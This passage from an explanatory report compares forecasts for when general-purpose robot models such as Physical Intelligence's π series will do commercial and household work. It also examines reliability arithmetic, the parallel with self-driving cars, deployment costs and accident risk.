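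The untuned reading therefore has some support on tasks the generalist was trained on, and much less on other tasks. The Toyota team's untuned model did not significantly beat a single-task model in any of the eight real-world comparisons. That result may understate what such models can do, because the team later found an error in how it had prepared the pre-training data, and π0.7 is a newer and more capable system. But π0.7 was compared with fine-tuned versions of an older generalist. Beating them doesn't establish that it would beat a strong system built from scratch, let alone "any specialist system".

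The evidence for the tuned reading is stronger, because both π0 and the Toyota model beat learned specialists after fine-tuning. But none of these experiments included a hand-engineered specialist, such as a welding arm or one of Ambi's package sorters, which would be much harder to beat at its own job. A robot that attempts to assemble 1,000 boxes a day with a 90% success rate leaves 100 failures for somebody to deal with.

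## When general-purpose robots will arrive, and how the forecasts compare with progress

Forecasts about general-purpose robots often disagree because they refer to different milestones. The *first useful job* milestone is reached when a robot with a general learned model does work that a business wants done. *Many industrial jobs* means such robots working across warehouses, factories, farms and building sites at a price employers will pay. A *dependable home robot* does the chores in an unfamiliar home and rarely needs a person to step in. The most distant milestone is Physical Intelligence's aim, *any robot doing any task*.

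### The forecasts in order

When Physical Intelligence released π0 on 31 October 2024, it forecast "major advances" within a year in planning long jobs, self-improvement, robustness and safety, but it didn't specify what would count as major.

Hausman and Groom gave TBPN a much longer timescale in April 2025, if the show's digest is accurate. The digest describes a 15-year timeline, similar to that of self-driving cars, as a "realistic prior", or reasonable starting assumption. Either man may have given this figure, which probably refers to a dependable home robot and would put its arrival around 2040. They also wanted robots to be 98% to 99% reliable before going into homes, with a remote operator finishing the job when a robot failed. They liked the idea of robots doing housework overnight, when a failure would disturb nobody.

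Levine was more optimistic that September. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when a robot would be able to run a house by itself. Levine said it would probably take less than ten years and, when pressed for a median, answered, "I think five is a good median," which means even odds by 2030. He hoped robots would do their first useful job within one or two years.

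Levine described a robot that could run a house for six months or a year after the owner asked for dinner at six and clean laundry on Saturdays. He said the estimate depended on some luck and on unanswered research questions. Patel suggested that such a robot could also do most blue-collar work, but Levine would not estimate what share of physical labour robots could do by then. He expected robots' responsibilities to grow gradually, from making coffee to running the coffee shop.

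Hausman told Sequoia Capital in late 2025 that he had expected it to take about five years for a robot to do something valuable in a commercial setting. He thought his company had managed it about two months before the interview, when the company was less than two years old. Springenberg was more cautious, saying that the models still needed to improve a lot before businesses could rely on them every day, and that robots would meet a long list of rare problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

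Alfred Lin of Sequoia then asked Hausman how long it would take to achieve generalization and performance. Hausman discussed self-driving cars but gave no date. He also could not say how many kinds of jobs the models could already do, because the company only finds out what a model can do by testing it after training.

Hausman's remark about commercial work is compatible with Levine's forecast, since they concern different milestones. The two forecasts for homes are harder to reconcile. If TBPN Digest is right, founders of the same company, speaking within five months of each other, gave dates about ten years apart. They may have meant different things by a home robot, but the gap is a good reason not to treat either date as precise.

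### How reliable a robot has to be

Hausman's case for early deployment depends on how much failure customers will accept. He told Sequoia that for many tasks, "even if you're at 95 percent reliability, you're totally fine." His example was a laundry robot that folds one item in a hundred badly, which is 99% reliability. Even at 95%, the owner would have to refold only about two items in a load of 40, which hardly matters.

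Reliability matters much more when a job has many steps and each depends on the one before. If a robot succeeds at each of *n* steps with probability *p*, the failures are independent, and the robot cannot recover from any of them, its chance of finishing the job is *pⁿ*. With 20 steps, 95% reliability at each step gives a 36% chance of finishing. At 99% the chance is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%.

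Recovery changes this a great deal. Suppose the robot notices a share *r* of its failed steps in time to try once more. Its chance of getting through each step becomes

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*rp*

If *p* is 95% and the robot catches half its failures, *s* is about 97.4% and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 59%. If it catches every failure, the chance of finishing rises to 95%. A fairly clumsy robot can still finish long jobs if it can notice and undo its mistakes.

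Levine made a similar point to Patel. A badly folded T-shirt is easy to see and fold again, whereas a chatbot's user may never find out that an answer was wrong. But some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed by trying again. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, lists cooking as a hard case because timing makes many errors impossible to undo. The formula is also too optimistic because whatever caused the first failure, such as bad lighting, may make the second attempt fail too.

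A person can step in when the robot fails instead, but that costs money. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that π0.6 ran the laundry robot by itself 92% of the time and packed 165 items an hour in the warehouse trial. Over an eight-hour shift, the remaining 8% comes to about 38 minutes of human control. At the warehouse's packing rate, if 5% of attempts needed help, a person would have to step in about eight times an hour. At 1%, it would be less than twice an hour, and one person could look after several robots. Ultra, the packing company, told Physical Intelligence that π0.6 had made its remote intervention team's work less tiring, but it still had the team at that point.

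So 95% is enough for some jobs, mainly those where a failure does little harm and somebody can fix it. Hausman seems to accept that the standard is often higher. The show notes for his 17 March 2026 interview with The Generalist, *Why Robots Still Struggle With Simple Tasks*, list among its topics why robots need "far higher reliability than language models", though that is the host's wording.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

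Lin noted that self-driving cars had been impressive in 2007, when teams raced them in a US government challenge, but were still struggling with freeways in 2025. Hausman answered that a laundry robot can fail one time in a hundred and still be fine, but a car that fails catastrophically that often is useless. He added that today's robots start with models that have some common sense, and with the lessons from those years of work on cars. On the other hand, a general robot has many applications instead of one, though he said that so far this "doesn't seem to be that much harder".

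Levine gave Patel a more detailed version of this argument. In 2009, he said, engineers could build a car that saw well enough for a good demonstration, but its perception failed in new situations. A current model can look at a sign warning of a slippery floor and guess what might happen to someone who walks there, which no car of that time could do. Robots can also learn from mistakes more safely than cars can, just as a parent might let a child wash the dishes alone but not drive. Levine also said that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving, and he did not conclude that robots are an easier problem overall.

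These are good reasons to expect robots to do their first useful job sooner than the history of self-driving cars would suggest. They give less support for expecting a dependable home robot soon, because it has to cope with many more situations. Benjie Holson, who set the Robot Olympics challenges, compared robots with self-driving cars in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He said Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024, the same 15-year gap that TBPN Digest reports.

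Holson has nevertheless become more optimistic. He expected his hardest challenges to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within about three months. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. That makes 2032 his earliest date, two years after Levine's median. He thinks that reliability and safety are the biggest remaining obstacles, and that each step towards generalization takes about ten times as much data.

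According to TBPN Digest, the founders noted that Waymo does better than Tesla with far fewer cars on the road, so more data does not automatically produce a better system. This complicates Hausman's expectation that deployed robots will supply the data that current models lack. A robot practising its own task may learn more from each hour than a car that only records a human driver, but given the history of driving, he has little reason to assume that a large fleet will be enough.

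### Where to deploy first, and the risk of accidents

Hausman told Sequoia that tasks where failure could be catastrophic were probably not the best to start with. He said the same of homes, which require a lot of generalization and raise questions of privacy and safety. He expected more places to become suitable as the models improved. Springenberg mentioned lending robots to the company's own employees to fold their laundry as a cautious way to begin in homes.

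According to Peak XV's summary, Hausman and Equi also discussed why the industry is moving so fast that "accidents are probably coming before the technology is ready". The summary doesn't specify what kind of accident they meant. The worry is reasonable even if serious failures are rare. If one task in 10,000 ended in damage or injury, 1,000 robots doing 50 tasks a day would cause five such incidents daily. A success rate of 95% or 99% doesn't measure how bad the failures are.

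The type of robot also matters. Holson told Scientific American that a humanoid needs sudden, powerful movements to keep its balance, and falls over if it loses power. He prefers arms on a wheeled base, the kind of robot Physical Intelligence used to test π0.5 in homes. The choice of task still matters, because a wheeled robot can also drop a knife or spill boiling water.

### How the forecasts have done so far

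The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, October 2024: major advances within a year | Research progress | Partly met |
| Hausman and Groom, April 2025: about 15 years | Dependable home robot, probably | Too early to judge |
| Levine, September 2025: one or two years | First useful job | Met |
| Levine, September 2025: median of five years | Dependable home robot | Not reached, with almost four years left |
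| Hausman's earlier expectation, recalled in late 2025: about five years | First useful job | Arrived about three years early |

Physical Intelligence did well on its October 2024 forecast, though not in every area. Within six months, π0.5 was planning and attempting chores in unfamiliar homes, a real advance in planning and robustness. Self-improvement came with π*0.6 in November 2025, only weeks late. Longer tasks took until March 2026, when the company announced that a new memory system let its models handle complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Progress on safety is difficult to judge because the company mainly reports success rates and speeds, which do not measure harm.

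### Robots in businesses

Robots have started doing useful jobs. Besides the packing and laundry robots, Physical Intelligence has shown the wheel loader in Utah working commercially with nobody inside it. Other companies' robots are doing useful work too. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels met the quality standard.

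Hausman's threshold was fairly low, however. Robots built for one purpose were already doing valuable work, and the roboticists Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of warehouse picking robots above 99%. A general model could now do some commercial work as well.

Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in October 2026, although investors had valued it at $11.5 billion earlier in the year, according to the Bloomberg report that Dina relays. Its rival Skild AI, which also makes software for robot learning, said in September that its annual run-rate revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $100 million, so customers will pay for this kind of technology. The two companies' revenues differ partly because Hausman chose to put research before sales.

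Robots are still some way from doing many industrial jobs, and the company has conceded that "real-world robotic applications are not easy". Its online service has attracted partners in farming, cooking and manufacturing, with robots running in Japan, Switzerland and the United States. These firms still have to collect demonstrations, train a model, watch it fail and collect more data. One had trouble with garments that were inside out, and another with an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop.

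In a February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain found that only one of the 11 object-handling tasks they assessed was in full commercial use: picking and placing varied items in warehouses. They judged that robots could sort packages, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom reasonably well in controlled tests. Robots had serious limitations on the other seven tasks, including connecting cables inside a computer and assembling IKEA furniture, even in the laboratory. The survey came out before π0.7, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

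They found that robots were usually three to ten times slower than people. But a robot can work 20 hours a day, so they considered speed a smaller problem than *transfer*, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. This supports Hausman's emphasis on generalization. It also explains why a warehouse can use robots sooner than a building site, since the warehouse's owner can arrange it to suit them.

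Cost may hold robots back even when they can do the work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) puts that rate at about 3% a year in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Prices would then fall by about 70% over 40 years. If they fell by 10% a year instead, the same drop would take about 12 years.

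So the 40-year figure depends heavily on whether the past is a good guide. A generalist could change the calculation by letting one robot do more of a worker's job. 최 reports that a robot with a camera can already weld, but that automating the rest of a welder's work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as paying a person. If one general model could handle those tasks, the employer might not need a separate machine or engineering project for each. Nobody has yet shown this for a job as varied as a welder's.

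### Robots in homes

1X now sells a humanoid home robot, Neo, for $20,000 or $500 a month, but it still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics told the magazine that robots would not do useful work in homes for another ten years. He also thinks the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed, so he disagrees with Hausman about the method as well as the date.

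Rivière and Denain are more hopeful about a limited home robot. They think one that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at $20,000. That is lower than the 98% to 99% in TBPN Digest's summary, and laundry and tidying are the household tasks robots have come closest to mastering. Such a robot would still do far less than Levine wants. In the survey, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish, and the best robot at loading a dishwasher could not handle forks and knives.

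Levine gave his forecast only even odds, but it could still come true, since almost four years remain and robots have improved quickly since he made it. They would have to go from complex tasks that take about ten minutes to months of housework, in homes where people move the furniture and leave things in unexpected places. Holson's minimum of six years seems the safer estimate for a robot that does most of the chores, though one that only folds laundry and tidies up could arrive sooner.

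### Any robot doing any task

There is much less evidence about when, or whether, one model will be able to control any robot at any task. A robot that appears to succeed at a new task may have had relevant training data. MIT Technology Review, as *Media Monitor* summarises it, reports that Physical Intelligence later found a little such data that may explain how π0.7 came close to loading the air fryer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. His claim is too sweeping if applied to robots in general, because some are already in commercial use, but those robots do narrow jobs and most use models fine-tuned for them.

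Outsiders also have few chances to check progress for themselves. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try, so they mostly have to judge from videos. Physical Intelligence's online service gives developers who own a robot a better chance to check. It may show how much extra training each new job requires, and whether that amount falls as the models improve.
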